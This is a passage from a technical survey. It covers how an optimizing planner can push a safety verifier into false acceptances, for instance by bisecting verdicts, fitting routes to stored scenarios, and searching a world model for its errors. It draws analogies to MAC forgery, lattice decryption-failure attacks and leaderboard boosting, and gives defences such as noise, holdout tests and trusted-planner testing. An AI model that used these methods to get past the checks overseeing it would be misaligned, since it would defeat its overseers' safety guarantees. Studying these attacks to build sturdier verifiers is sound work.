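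The argument fails for schemes that add randomness, because several tags may then be valid for the same message. In an artificial example, a designer takes a sound scheme with a 128-bit key and attaches a number i and a bit b to each tag. The sender always sets i to 0, and the receiver then ignores the attachment. If i is not 0, the receiver also requires b to equal the i-th bit of the key. A forger with a single attempt gains nothing from this, because a new message still needs a valid original tag. But a forger with one genuine message can alter its attachment and learn one bit of the key from whether the receiver still accepts it. None of these queries is a forgery, because the message is genuine every time, but after 128 of them the forger has the whole key and can forge anything.

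Some serious proposals had a milder form of this weakness, including one whose security came from random noise in the tags. Dodis and colleagues give a general repair for schemes whose tags don't reveal the message. The repair adds a little randomness and one short hash calculation to each tag.

These results concern the first forgery. Later ones often take much less work. *Multiple forgery attacks against Message Authentication Codes* (McGrew and Fluhrer, 2005) showed this for several widely used schemes, and *MAC Reforgeability* (Black and Cochran, 2009) extended the analysis to most of the well-known ones. In many practical schemes, two messages with the same tag have also left the algorithm in the same internal state, so their tags will still agree after the forger adds the same ending to both. If tags came from a truly random function, a forger would learn nothing about other messages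 from a shared tag. With 128-bit tags, finding the first matching pair takes about 2⁶⁴ tagged messages, but each forgery after that typically takes only one more tagged message.

Black and Cochran propose a scheme in which guessing remains an attacker's best strategy at most settings. With 24-bit tags, they expect one forgery to succeed after 2³² genuine messages and 2²⁴ (about 17 million) attempts. They add that so many wrong guesses would give the receiver plenty of warning.

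### Decryption failures

In lattice-based encryption, the secret key and every encrypted message (ciphertext) contain small random numbers. The receiver uses the key to cancel most of this randomness and rounds off what is left. Very occasionally, too much is left and the receiver recovers the wrong message. In *(One) failure is not an option* (2020), D’Anvers, Rossi and Virdia studied a scheme in which this happens to an ordinary ciphertext with probability 2⁻¹¹⁹.

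The failures have a simple geometry. The key's random numbers form an arrow S in a space of 1,536 dimensions, and those of the ciphertext form an arrow C. Decryption fails, to a close approximation, when

|S| |C| cos θ > 2,048,

where θ is the angle between the arrows. (The receiver's calculation repeats this comparison for several hundred rearrangements of C, and one success is enough for a failure.) In so many dimensions, two random arrows are almost always nearly at right angles, with a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A ciphertext that fails must therefore be unusually long or point unusually close to the direction of the secret.

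An attacker can't construct such a ciphertext directly, because standard schemes derive its random numbers from the message by a fixed procedure. But the attacker can generate many ciphertexts privately, estimate each one's chance of failing and submit only the most promising. Before the first failure, the attacker can select ciphertexts only by the length of C. From the first failing ciphertext, the attacker learns roughly where S points and can then select by direction as well. Each new failure improves the estimate of that direction.

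| Failures found | Cosine between estimated and true direction | Total queries, relative to one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1.58 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 1.58 |

The cosines are averages from the researchers' simulations, and the query counts come from their model of the attack. Finding thirty failures takes only 58% more queries than finding one, and 25% more computation if the attacker has a quantum computer. An attacker with enough failures can recover the key, so D’Anvers and colleagues conclude that designers should make even one failure infeasible to find. In the scheme they studied, finding the first failure takes about 2¹⁰² queries, far more than the limit of 2⁶⁴ often used in security analyses.

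An attacker with many targets can find the first failure with less work. D'Anvers and colleagues studied this for ss-ntru-pke, an older scheme with a claimed security level of 2¹⁹⁸ operations. They let the attacker send up to 2⁶⁴ queries to each of 2⁶⁴ keys. The attacker looks for a first failure under any key, then concentrates on that key. This attack takes 2⁹⁶·⁶ operations, compared with 2¹³⁹·⁶ for an attack on a single key. D'Anvers and Batsleer later improved this kind of attack in *Multitarget Decryption Failure Attacks and their Application to Saber and Kyber*.

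However, rare failures are not necessarily easy to find. In *Provable security against decryption failure attacks from LWE*, Majenz and Sisinni construct a reasonably efficient lattice scheme that still fails occasionally, and prove that it meets one of the conditions for security against attackers who look for failures.

### From these systems to a world model

The secret key has no full counterpart in a verifier. A filter can scramble an address before looking it up because it only has to recognise whether the address is on the list. If a verifier scrambled a route before checking it, it would be checking a different route. Similar braking points have similar physical outcomes, so the verifier has to treat them similarly, and bisection relies on this regularity. Keeping the friction value secret adds little protection when ten verdicts locate the braking limit to within a millimetre.

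A secret key can still protect the parts of a verifier that work like a filter, such as the table of simulation results stored under short fingerprints. If the fingerprint function is public, a planner can search on its own computer for a dangerous route that shares a fingerprint with a harmless one. If the function depends on the key, the planner has to search by querying the verifier, and those queries count against any query budget.

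The filter's error rate is also a stronger guarantee than a world model's. It holds for every unlisted address, because the hash functions don't depend on what an address means. A world model's ε is an average over routes from D, and a planner may know before its first query that routes over newly coated floors are riskier than average. However, Naor and Yogev's adversary has the list, so it recognises a false positive immediately. A planner could copy their learning attack by fitting its own model to the verdicts and searching that model privately, but the fitted model would include the wrong friction value in aisle twelve with nothing to mark it as wrong.

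The warehouse floor is the nearest equivalent to the broom filter's true list. The database checks the disk before it relies on a yes, so a false positive only wastes time. The robot checks the floor by driving on it, so by then it has already acted on the yes. The repair also has to correct the cause of the error. If the operator blocks only the route that overran the crossing, the verifier will keep accepting neighbouring routes. Correcting the friction value fixes them all, but it requires evidence from outside the model. Rebuilding the model later from old measurements would bring the error back, much as re-adding a deleted item can bring back an error in a filter.

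The limit for deterministic authentication also applies to a planner that can predict every verdict except a false acceptance. Its chance of getting a false acceptance in k queries is at most k times the chance for its best single attempt. That single attempt's chance can be far higher than ε, and it is close to 1 for a planner that has read the contractors' invoice. Near the edge of the accepted region, a planner without the model can't predict the verdicts, so it learns from them even when every route it submits is safe. The forger in the artificial example learned the key in the same way, from messages that were all genuine. The receiver could treat many rejected tags as a warning, but rejected routes are a normal part of planning.

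The first decryption failure corresponds to the first false acceptance that the planner recognises as one. That acceptance identifies a place, a speed and a braking distance, and because errors cluster, the planner may need only a few more queries to find the next one. The 58% figure doesn't apply to world models, since it depends on an exact formula for when decryption fails, and nobody has such a formula for a world model's mistakes. Engineers also can't easily follow the advice to make the first failure too rare to find. Cryptographers can choose parameters that make the probability of failure as low as 2⁻¹¹⁹, but the error rate of a measured floor plan depends on the measurements. A company that runs one planner in many warehouses, each with its own world model, also gives the planner many places to look for that first error.

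The lattice attack also weakens a defence that seemed promising for the warehouse: letting the planner choose only among routes that a separate route-finder has drawn from D. D'Anvers and colleagues' attacker is under a similar restriction, able to select ciphertexts but not design them. A planner with its own copy of the route-finder could likewise generate millions of routes privately and submit only the few that resemble an earlier false acceptance.

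## What does the theory of reused test data say about a queried verifier?

In some verifiers, the secret is a stored set of simulated scenarios used to test each plan, rather than a key like a filter's. Statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which analysts test one idea after another on the same data, and have worked out how many queries the data can support before the answers become unreliable.

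Suppose the engineers use the world model to generate 10,000 scenarios. Each one fixes how people walk, how heavy the load is and how the sensors err during a trip. The verifier tests every proposed route in the same 10,000 scenarios and counts those in which the robot overruns a crossing. If the robot overruns in 100 of them, the verifier estimates the failure probability at 1% and compares this with the limit in the specification. This is the fixed-seed sampling verifier described earlier. The engineers might store the scenarios to save computing time, or to let an auditor reproduce every verdict.

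Its sampling errors therefore stay the same from query to query. If the 10,000 contain too few people in aisle three at a certain moment, every route that passes through the aisle at that moment will look safer than it is.

### Queries about a population

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) introduced the formal setting now called adaptive data analysis. An analyst wants to learn about a population, which is a probability distribution over possible data points. A *mechanism* holds n data points drawn independently from the population and answers the analyst's questions. Each question is a *statistical query*, a function that gives every possible data point a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the function's average over the population, and the mechanism's answer must be within a tolerance α of it. The analyst asks k queries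 and may choose each one after seeing all the earlier answers. The problem is to determine how large k can be before some answer misses by more than α.

In the warehouse, the population is all the scenarios the world model could generate, and the data points are the 10,000 stored scenarios. The planner is the analyst, and the verifier is the mechanism. Each route defines a query that equals 1 for scenarios in which the robot would overrun a crossing and 0 for the others. The correct answer to that query is the route's failure probability according to the world model.

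The obvious mechanism reports the average over its own data. If somebody fixes the query before drawing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr(the sample average is off by more than t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For k fixed queries, the chance that at least one answer is off by more than t is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is at most 2k e^(−2nt²). This is the union bound, which also gave the kε limit on blind search. With n = 10,000 data points and 95% confidence, one answer is within 1.4 percentage points of the truth, a thousand answers are all within 2.3 points, and a million are all within 3.0. The error bound grows slowly because it depends on k only through its logarithm.

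Hoeffding's inequality treats the query as fixed and the data as random. Once the planner has received an answer, its next query can depend on the data. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* that two queries can be enough to get a misleading answer if answers have unlimited precision. The first query could give each possible scenario its own decimal place, so that the digits of the answer would show which scenarios are stored. The second could be 1 for exactly those scenarios and 0 for all others. Its average would be 1 over the stored data but could be close to 0 over the population.

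### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Rounding the answers prevents this trick, but a slower one still works. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes it for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants predict hidden labels, such as whether each photo in a set is good or bad. The organiser scores every submission on some of the labels and publishes the scores on a leaderboard, then uses the remaining labels for the final ranking.

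Without looking at the photos, the attacker can submit many sets of labels chosen by coin flips and keep those that score at least half right. It can then label each photo by majority vote among the sets it kept and submit those labels.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 10,000 labels. A random submission gets 50% of them right on average, with a standard deviation of half a point, so its score typically differs from 50% by about 0.4 points. A submission that scores 50.4% is hardly better than a coin flip on any one photo, but a vote among many such submissions combines their small advantages.

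A slightly stronger version reverses the submissions that score below half instead of discarding them, which turns 49.6% into 50.4%. With 1,000 submissions, each photo then gets about 504 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is right with probability

Φ(√(2k/(πn))) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The final submission therefore scores about 60% on the leaderboard. On photos outside the leaderboard set it still gets 50%, because the coin flips contain no information about them. With 10,000 submissions the leaderboard score would be 79%, and with 100,000 it would be 99%.

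These figures are calculated rather than measured. For the original version, which discards the lower half, the same calculation gives about 57% for 1,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt simulated that version with 4,000 labels on the leaderboard and 8,000 held back. The leaderboard score improved with more submissions, while the score on the held-back labels stayed close to 50%.

The bound for 1,000 submissions fixed in advance was 2.3 points, and the final submission is off by 10. The bound applies to the thousand random guesses, because the attacker could have written them all down before the organiser chose the labels. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores. Dwork and colleagues note that plain averages can fail after a single round of adaptivity.

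The attacker uses only one bit from each score, whether it is above or below half. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if the published scores are off by up to about 1/√n, which is one point here. Kaggle, a company that runs such competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is too fine to stop the attack. In the real Kaggle competition that Blum and Hardt examined, however, the leaderboard and final scores differed by no more than chance would explain. The attack shows how far scores can drift, but they may usually drift much less.

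### A route that suits the stored scenarios

A planner has less freedom than a competitor because it can't choose a route's outcome separately in each scenario, but it can still combine many small choices. Suppose a route passes 20 crossings, and the planner can pick one of ten time slots for each. In the world model, every slot at every crossing has the same 0.1% chance of an overrun, independent of the others. Any combination therefore fails in about 2% of trips, which is more than the 1.5% the specification allows.

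In 10,000 stored scenarios, each slot at a crossing has ten overruns on average. The number varies by chance, and the lowest count among ten slots is about 5.5. If the verifier reports its estimated failure probability, the planner can change one slot at a time and keep each change that lowers the estimate. After 181 queries, the planner has chosen the slot with the fewest overruns at each of the 20 crossings. The resulting route overruns in about 109 of the stored scenarios, so the verifier estimates the risk at 1.1% and accepts the route.

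This would be a false acceptance even if the world model were perfect. For a route chosen in advance, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.14 points, so a gap of 0.9 points would almost never occur. The planner created the gap by lowering the reported risk, which is the optimizer's curse repeated at 20 crossings. If the verifier returned only verdicts, the planner would need more queries, because a verdict changes only when the estimate passes 1.5%. It could keep the route close to that limit and check which changes turn a rejection into an acceptance.

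One solution is to limit what the planner can propose. With ten slots at each of 20 crossings, there are 10²⁰ possible routes, and the engineers can apply the union bound to all of them instead of to the routes the planner submits. A million stored scenarios are then enough to put every estimate within half a percentage point of the truth, with 95% confidence, in whatever order the planner searches. Dwork and colleagues say that adaptivity makes no difference when the data are sufficient for every query the analyst could ask. Continuous choices, such as braking points, require a measure of complexity instead of a count.

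At the same accuracy, each additional yes-or-no choice in a plan requires about 14,000 more scenarios. That is practical for routes with a few hundred choices, but a computer program with a million free bits would need about 14 billion scenarios.

### How many queries can the data support?

Without a limit on queries, the mechanism has to change its answers. Dwork and colleagues proved that it can answer many more queries if it adds a little independent random noise to each average. The noise hides the influence of any single data point, a property called *differential privacy*. Anything the analyst calculates from the noisy answers, including the next query, has the same property, so that query can't be closely fitted to the stored data. On the leaderboard, noise of a few percentage points would make it hard to tell a score of 50.4% from one of 49.6%, while leaving every score roughly right.

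Liu and colleagues summarise how the largest error grows with the number of queries, leaving out constant factors. The last column follows from their formulas.

| Queries and answers | Largest error | Data needed for 1,000 times as many queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, plain averages | √(log k / n) | Slightly more |
| Adaptive, plain averages | √(k/n) | 1,000 times as much |
| Adaptive, averages with noise | k^(1/4)/√n | About 32 times as much |

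For a fixed tolerance, n data points are therefore enough to answer about n² adaptive queries with noisy averages. With 10,000 data points that would be around 100 million queries, but only if the tolerance is loose. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improves the dependence on tolerance, with a proof checked by computer. Its mechanism needs about √k/α + 1/α² data points to answer k queries within tolerance α, compared with √k/α² before. For a million queries and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 110,000 data points instead of 10 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. At the same tolerance, 10,000 data points would support only about 10,000 queries.

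In general, no efficient mechanism can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen queries from n data points. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) first proved a limit of about n³, and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered it to n². In both proofs, the analyst knows the population, uses the answers to work out which data points the mechanism holds, and then asks a query on which those points are unrepresentative.

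The analyst identifies the data points by a method designed for catching film pirates. A studio can put a different pattern of hidden marks in each customer's copy, so that a pirated copy can be traced to at least one of its sources even if it was spliced together from several. In the proofs, each query puts a mark of 0 or 1 on every possible data point, and the stored data points correspond to the pirates. The mechanism has to base its answers on the marks on its own data, so over many queries the answers come to resemble those marks. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² queries to find one data point, then removes that point from later queries and repeats the process, for a total of about n³ queries. Steinke and Ullman reduce the total to about n² with a code that identifies the points one after another during a single run.

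A mechanism could resist the attack by using the marks on data points it doesn't hold, since these contain information about the population. The analyst therefore encrypts each mark so that only a mechanism holding that data point can decrypt it. This encryption requires one-way functions, so the same assumption that protects Naor and Yogev's filters helps the attacker here.

The n² limit also applies only when there are far more possible data points than stored ones. If there were only a few hundred possible scenarios, 10,000 samples would represent them all accurately. When the set of possible data points is known and finite, slow mechanisms can answer many more than n² queries, and the data they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, k. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, proved that these mechanisms use close to the least data possible.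 But the known methods take time proportional to the number of possible data points, which is infeasible if a scenario takes even 100 bits to describe.

### When the verifier can make more data

These impossibility results may overstate the difficulty for a verifier with its own simulator. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) points out that the results ruling out efficient mechanisms with less data assume the mechanism must work for any population. A warehouse verifier has to handle only one population, and it can draw new scenarios from that population at any time.

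If the verifier draws 10,000 new scenarios for every query, the planner can't use earlier answers to fit a route to them. The union bound then holds even for adaptive queries, and a million estimates would all be within 3 points of the true values, but the verifier would have to simulate 10 billion trips. Its sampling error would also change with each query, so a planner could resubmit a borderline route until it passed, and the operator would have to count each resubmission as another query.

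The n² limit therefore matters most when simulation is slow or when the scenarios come from recordings of real people, which the operator can't produce on demand. Recordings are also rarely independent. For example, the 10,000 scenarios might be 100 variations on each of 100 recorded shifts. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) study this kind of data in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*. They allow only queries that would almost certainly get an accurate answer if the analyst fixed them in advance. Even with this restriction, mechanisms that add noise can answer only about n adaptive queries, rather than n².

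In their proof, the data contain a few distinct elements, each repeated many times. The analyst takes one group of elements at a time and uses the noisy answers to work out which member of the group is in the data. If the variations on each shift added almost nothing new, the 10,000 scenarios would support roughly 100², or 10,000, queries. An operator who counted the scenarios as independent would expect them to support 10,000², or 100 million.

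### Can a reproducible verifier be safe?

Operators and regulators have good reasons to want a deterministic verifier, which always gives the same answers to the same sequence of queries. But the mechanisms that stay accurate for n² queries against every analyst all rely on random noise. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, proved that randomness is necessary. For every deterministic mechanism, there is a population on which some analyst with unlimited computing power has at least a 90% chance of forcing an error of more than 10 points within about n log n queries.

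The proof uses the same idea as bisection, but the analyst narrows down the stored data instead of a braking point. Suppose there are 200,000 equally likely scenarios, numbered in order, and the verifier has stored 10,000 of them. The analyst knows the verifier's program but not its data, so it lists every set of scenarios the verifier could have stored and calculates what the verifier would answer with each set.

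The analyst then considers queries that ask what share of all scenarios have a number up to j. When j is 0, the answer has to be near 0, and when j is 200,000, it has to be near 1. Somewhere in between, most of the possible sets switch from an answer below one half to one above it. Increasing j by one changes the query's value for only one scenario, so only sets that contain that scenario can give a different answer. The sets therefore can't all switch at once, and at some j they are divided. The analyst asks that query, and any accurate answer rules out at least a tenth of the sets. (Scenarios that appear in most of the remaining sets need separate treatment, but there are never many of them.)

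At that rate, about 1.2 million queries leave only the true set. The analyst can then choose between two final queries, one that equals 1 only on the stored scenarios and one that equals 1 on every scenario. Both equal 1 on all the verifier's data, so the verifier has to give the same answer to both, but the correct answer is at most 5% for the first and 100% for the second.

This argument applies to verifiers that evaluate a query only on their own data. Cohen and colleagues extend it to verifiers that examine the whole query by hiding the real scenarios among an enormous number of decoys with random values. They used ChatGPT to find this part of the proof.

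A few secret random bits raise the limit only slightly. If the mechanism has b of them, the analyst can include their possible values in its list of possibilities, and the limit rises only to about n log n + b queries. A verifier that generated all its noise from a secret 128-bit seed would gain about 128 queries against this analyst. A mechanism needs about n² random bits to reach n² queries.

However, no real planner could carry out this attack, because it would have to list 200,000^10,000 possible sets of scenarios, a number with about 53,000 digits. Cohen and colleagues also prove that a deterministic mechanism can answer about n² queries from any analyst with realistic computing power, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The mechanism gets a few random bits from half of its data by comparing blocks of data points to see which would come first in a sorted list. A pseudorandom generator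 stretches these bits into as much noise as the mechanism needs, and the mechanism adds the noise to averages over the other half.

A verifier with a fixed seed can therefore be safe, provided that the planner doesn't know the seed and the verifier uses it to add noise. An auditor who has the seed could still reproduce every verdict. Plain averages over stored scenarios are much riskier, because the boosting attack needs only random guesses and a majority vote.

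### Sampling error and model error

An operator can also let the planner search freely and check the results afterwards. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) shows that the check takes much less data than the search. In the simplest version, whoever ran a deterministic analysis publishes the answers to all k of its queries. Another user replays the analysis with those answers to recover every query, then checks the answers against new data. The queries were fixed before the user drew the new data, so about log k data points are enough, compared with about √k for the original analysis.

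The warehouse operator could collect 1,000 accepted routes and test them all on 10,000 new scenarios. Every estimate would be within 2.3 points of the route's true failure rate, again with 95% confidence, and usually much closer for rare failures. The route with the lucky time slots would probably show a failure rate of about 2% and fail the test. But if the planner received the results and resumed its search, the operator would need new scenarios for the next test.

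Ngo and Kim's guarantee applies to the population from which the user draws the new data, even if the original analysis used a different one. Here, new scenarios come from the world model, which always gives the patch of floor in aisle twelve a friction of 0.6. A route that brakes half a metre before the line therefore stops in time in all 10,000 stored scenarios, and would do so in a billion new ones, so the verifier estimates its failure probability at zero. That estimate is correct by the standard of adaptive data analysis, because the failure probability under the model is zero, but the real robot would still slide onto the crossing.

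The verifier's total error is the sum of two parts:

estimate − real risk = (estimate − model's risk) + (model's risk − real risk).

When the scenarios come from a simulator, all the proven results about adaptive data analysis concern the first part. The operator can make that part as small as they like by using more scenarios or carefully chosen noise, but neither changes the second part.

With data from the real warehouse, the theory can cover some of the second part. If cameras have recorded where people walked during 10,000 independent trips, the verifier can calculate how often the robot would have met someone on any proposed route. The population is then real pedestrian traffic, so the limits on adaptive queries apply to the real risk of meeting a person. This still assumes that future traffic resembles the recordings and that people wouldn't have walked differently if the robot had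 taken another route.

This method is harder to apply to the floor. A statistical query needs a known outcome for every data point, and the logs of earlier trips don't show where the robot would have stopped if it had braked later. The verifier has to calculate the stopping point from the braking formula, which contains the wrong friction value. To get the missing data, someone would have to measure the friction in front of the crossing in aisle twelve.

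## What happens when a planner searches a world model that has passed its tests?

Engineers can look for errors like the one in aisle twelve by running test routes and comparing each recorded stopping distance with the model's prediction. This finds the smooth patch more often than waiting for an overrun, because even a safe stop there takes twice the predicted distance. But if only one ordinary route in 1,000 involves braking on the patch, 1,000 test drives have about a 37% chance of missing it. If they do miss it, the model passes every test, and the engineers hand it to a planner whose routes may be nothing like the test routes.

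### Model exploitation

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn reward. If it practises in a model instead of the real environment, it may learn to rely on the model's mistakes. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) cites work from 1995 on behaviour that succeeds in simulation and fails in reality, and papers from 2018 and 2019 for the term. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose model of a maze lets it pass through walls. It also mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving. The robotaxi hadn't searched for that mistake, but the case shows how much a wrong model can matter.

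The usual defence is pessimism. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) summarises two such methods from 2020, MOReL, which discourages a program from entering regions where its model is uncertain, and MOPO, which penalises uncertain predictions. Training several models and seeing where they disagree is one way to measure uncertainty. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that pessimism also limits what a program can do in unfamiliar situations. They would rather repair the model by showing people pairs of imagined sequences from its uncertain regions and asking which looks more realistic. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 88% to 97%, but a program that knew the true maze made those comparisons in place of people. People would easily spot an agent passing through a wall, but they would be much less likely to notice a robot stopping in 0.34 metres on a floor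 where it needs 0.68.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the problem is almost unavoidable, at least in a weak sense. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of strategies in the reverse of their true order. When a program can vary its strategy continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the strategies correctly or rates them all the same. But the two misranked strategies may be almost equally good, so we can't infer from the theorem how much harm a planner will do.

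Pessimism works only if the model is noticeably uncertain where it is wrong. Two studies from July and August 2026 examine models that show no such uncertainty. These models are programs that are exactly right almost everywhere but leave out one rule.

### A missing rule in a small chess game

The July study, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), examines *code world models*, which are programs written by a language model. The language model receives the rules of a game and a sample of games played with random moves. It then writes a program that calculates the legal moves, the result of each move and the final score. An acceptance test replays the sample and accepts the program if it reproduces every recorded step. A planner then uses the program to simulate several hundred continuations before each move. No verifier operates between the planner and the program,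 so the planner can query any position.

Searching a tested world model works well with complete rules. In Connect Four, a planner using a program written by GPT-5.4-mini won 29 of 30 games against GPT-5.4-mini choosing moves directly. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked an accepted program on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. In the larger games, programs that passed the test were also right about practically every position the planner visited.

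To produce a failure, Aguilar Martín needed a rule that random players rarely trigger but good players often do. The base game is a kind of chess on a 5-by-5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. If both generals survive for 100 moves, the game is a draw. The added rule instead gives the win to whoever has more pieces after 100 moves. It decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. Games between two planners reached the move limit 43% of the time in one measurement and 28% in another.

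A program without this rule predicts a draw where the real game has a winner. It still gets a perfect score on the acceptance test unless the sample includes one of the rare games that the rule decides. To isolate the effect on play, Aguilar Martín wrote such a program by hand and matched a planner that used it against one with the full rules. The planner with the faulty program had a win rate of 0.404 over 2,400 games, counting draws as half a win, compared with 0.495 over another 2,400 games in which both planners had the full rules. With the faulty program, the planner lost 1.6 games for every one it won, even though the program was right about more than 98% of the positions the planner visited. The rule affects less than 1% of all positions, so the error barely changes an average over positions.

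Programs written by a language model failed in the same way. GPT-5.4-mini made 20 attempts to write a program from instructions that left out the added rule, and nine of the programs passed the test. The samples for those nine contained no game that the rule decided, and all nine programs did worse than the fair rate, by 0.154 on average. In ten other attempts the sample did include such a game, and the test rejected every program. The remaining attempt failed for an unrelated reason.

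Finding the error wasn't enough for the language model to fix it. In a follow-up, Aguilar Martín showed two GPT-5.4 models the correct score next to the program's wrong one, but all 12 attempts still left out the rule. When the instructions included the rule, all 20 attempts passed.

Aguilar Martín chose this rule because it was rare and important, so we can't infer from the result how common such omissions are. In Connect Four, every added rule that strongly affected play came up in at least 12% of random games. A test with 40 random games would miss a rule like that less than 1% of the time.

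### The danger law

Let r be the probability that one random game triggers the missing rule, and N the number of random games in the acceptance test. The tester is now the one searching, so by the earlier formula for independent search, all N games miss the rule with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. If the test accepts the faulty program, the planner's win rate falls by an amount that Aguilar Martín calls the *play cost*, which is 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091 in the chess game. If the test rejects the program, nobody uses it. The expected loss is therefore

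danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ.

In the chess game r is 0.0253, so a test with 40 games has a 36% chance of missing the rule, and the danger is 0.091 × 0.36, or about 0.033. With 80 games the chance of a miss falls to 13% and the danger to 0.012. It takes 180 games to reduce the chance of a miss to 1%.

The rarity r depends on random play, while the play cost depends on what the planner does. An error in a rule that comes up less often in random games is harder for the test to catch, but it does just as much damage if the planner still reaches it.

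The law is exact for a faulty program chosen before the sample is drawn. When a language model writes the program, the program depends on the sample, so the first factor has to be the average play cost of the programs that pass. The law also doesn't cover cases where the sample contains the rule but the language model fails to write it correctly.

Aguilar Martín measured the play cost by playing thousands of games, but this cost also has a provable upper bound. Let E be the set of pairs of a position and a move for which the faulty program gives a wrong answer. A query here is a request for the result of one imagined move, not a whole plan. Let q be the probability that the planner makes at least one query in E during a game.

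Now play each game twice with the same random numbers, once with the correct program and once with the faulty one. Until the planner makes a query in E, the two programs give identical answers, so the planner makes the same moves and the opponent makes the same replies. The results can differ only in games where a query lands in E, and then by at most one win. Hence

play cost ≤ q, and danger ≤ q × (1 − r)ᴺ.

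A planner that never queries the faulty region can't lose anything through the error, but one that queries it often may still choose good moves. In the chess game, planners actually reached the move limit in at least 28% of games, so q is at least 0.28. The measured loss of 0.091 is about a third of that lower bound.

### Testing with a trusted planner

Since the harm depends on which states the planner reaches, the acceptance test should include games that reach them too. Aguilar Martín showed how much this can matter with Beacon, a game designed as an extreme case. Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. They take turns choosing between two moves, one safe and one that loses immediately, and a player's own type determines which is safe. After eight safe moves each, both players guess the other's type, which they can work out from the moves they have seen. If only one player guesses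 right, that player wins, and otherwise the game is a draw. Competent players always reach this final round, but two random players reach it with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or one in 65,536.

The faulty world model's function for working out the opponent's type is correct until the final round, where it gives the opposite answer. Over 2,000 random games, the acceptance test compared the function's output with the truth 8,156 times and found no mismatches. The planner that used it then lost all 1,200 of its games against a planner with the correct function. When both planners had the correct function, every game was a draw. The play cost is therefore exactly 0.5. A test of 2,000 random games misses the final round 97% of the time, and multiplying that probability by the play cost gives a danger of 0.485.

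Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner that used the true rules. This game reached the final round, the test found 4 mismatches in 8,190 checks, and the verdict changed from accept to reject. The planner has to use the true rules because a planner guided by the model under test might steer away from the model's errors.

One game was enough only because every competent game of Beacon reaches the faulty region. Suppose instead that each of N test games comes from the trusted planner with probability λ, and that this planner meets an error in a fraction p of its games. The model then passes with probability at most (1 − λp)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−λpN). So if a model passes, the engineers can say with confidence 1 − δ that

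p ≤ ln(1/δ) / (λN).

With 8,000 test games, half of them from the trusted planner, p is at most 0.075%, or about one game in 1,300, at 95% confidence. The engineers must finish the model before they draw the test games, so the games serve as a holdout set.

This guarantee covers the trusted planner's games. A planner with other goals, or one that searches further ahead, may visit positions that the trusted planner never reaches. Aguilar Martín also tried a test that needs no trusted planner. It explores the true game directly, starting with the deepest positions, and found Beacon's error after 17 positions. But Beacon has very few branches, and in most games the number of positions grows exponentially with depth.

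Both tests need a source of correct answers, which a game provides automatically. To get them in the warehouse, the engineers would have to close the crossings to people and drive the fast, late-braking routes that a planner is likely to choose. One such drive over the patch in aisle twelve would show that the friction value is wrong.

### A cart and an unseen wall

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, August 2026) moves from board games to simulated machines. A cart starts near position 0 on a straight track, and at each of 80 steps the planner pushes it left or right. The cart can earn a small reward at the left end, beyond position −6, and a large one on the right, beyond position 12. A wall stops the cart before it can reach the large reward. The world model omits this wall but is otherwise exact.

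At each step, the planner compares about 200 sequences of pushes, using the model to predict the next 40 steps of each. It carries out the first push of the best sequence and then plans again. With the correct model, it goes left and earns an average return of 17.77. When the model omits the wall, the planner drives right, hits the real wall and stays there for the rest of the episode. This happened in every episode at all seven wall positions Aguilar Martín tried. With the wall at position 8, the average return was 0.02.

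Here the play cost is the planner's loss divided by the difference between 17.77 and the return from random pushes (about 0.5). It was close to 1 at every wall position, so moving the wall away from the start increased the danger only by making the wall harder for the acceptance test to detect.

| Wall position | Random runs that hit the wall (r) | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
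| 2 | 32% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.3% | 0.003 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.17 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.89 |

Aguilar Martín checked the middle column by running 300 separate acceptance tests with the wall at position 8. The faulty model passed 67% of them, which is within sampling error of the predicted rate.

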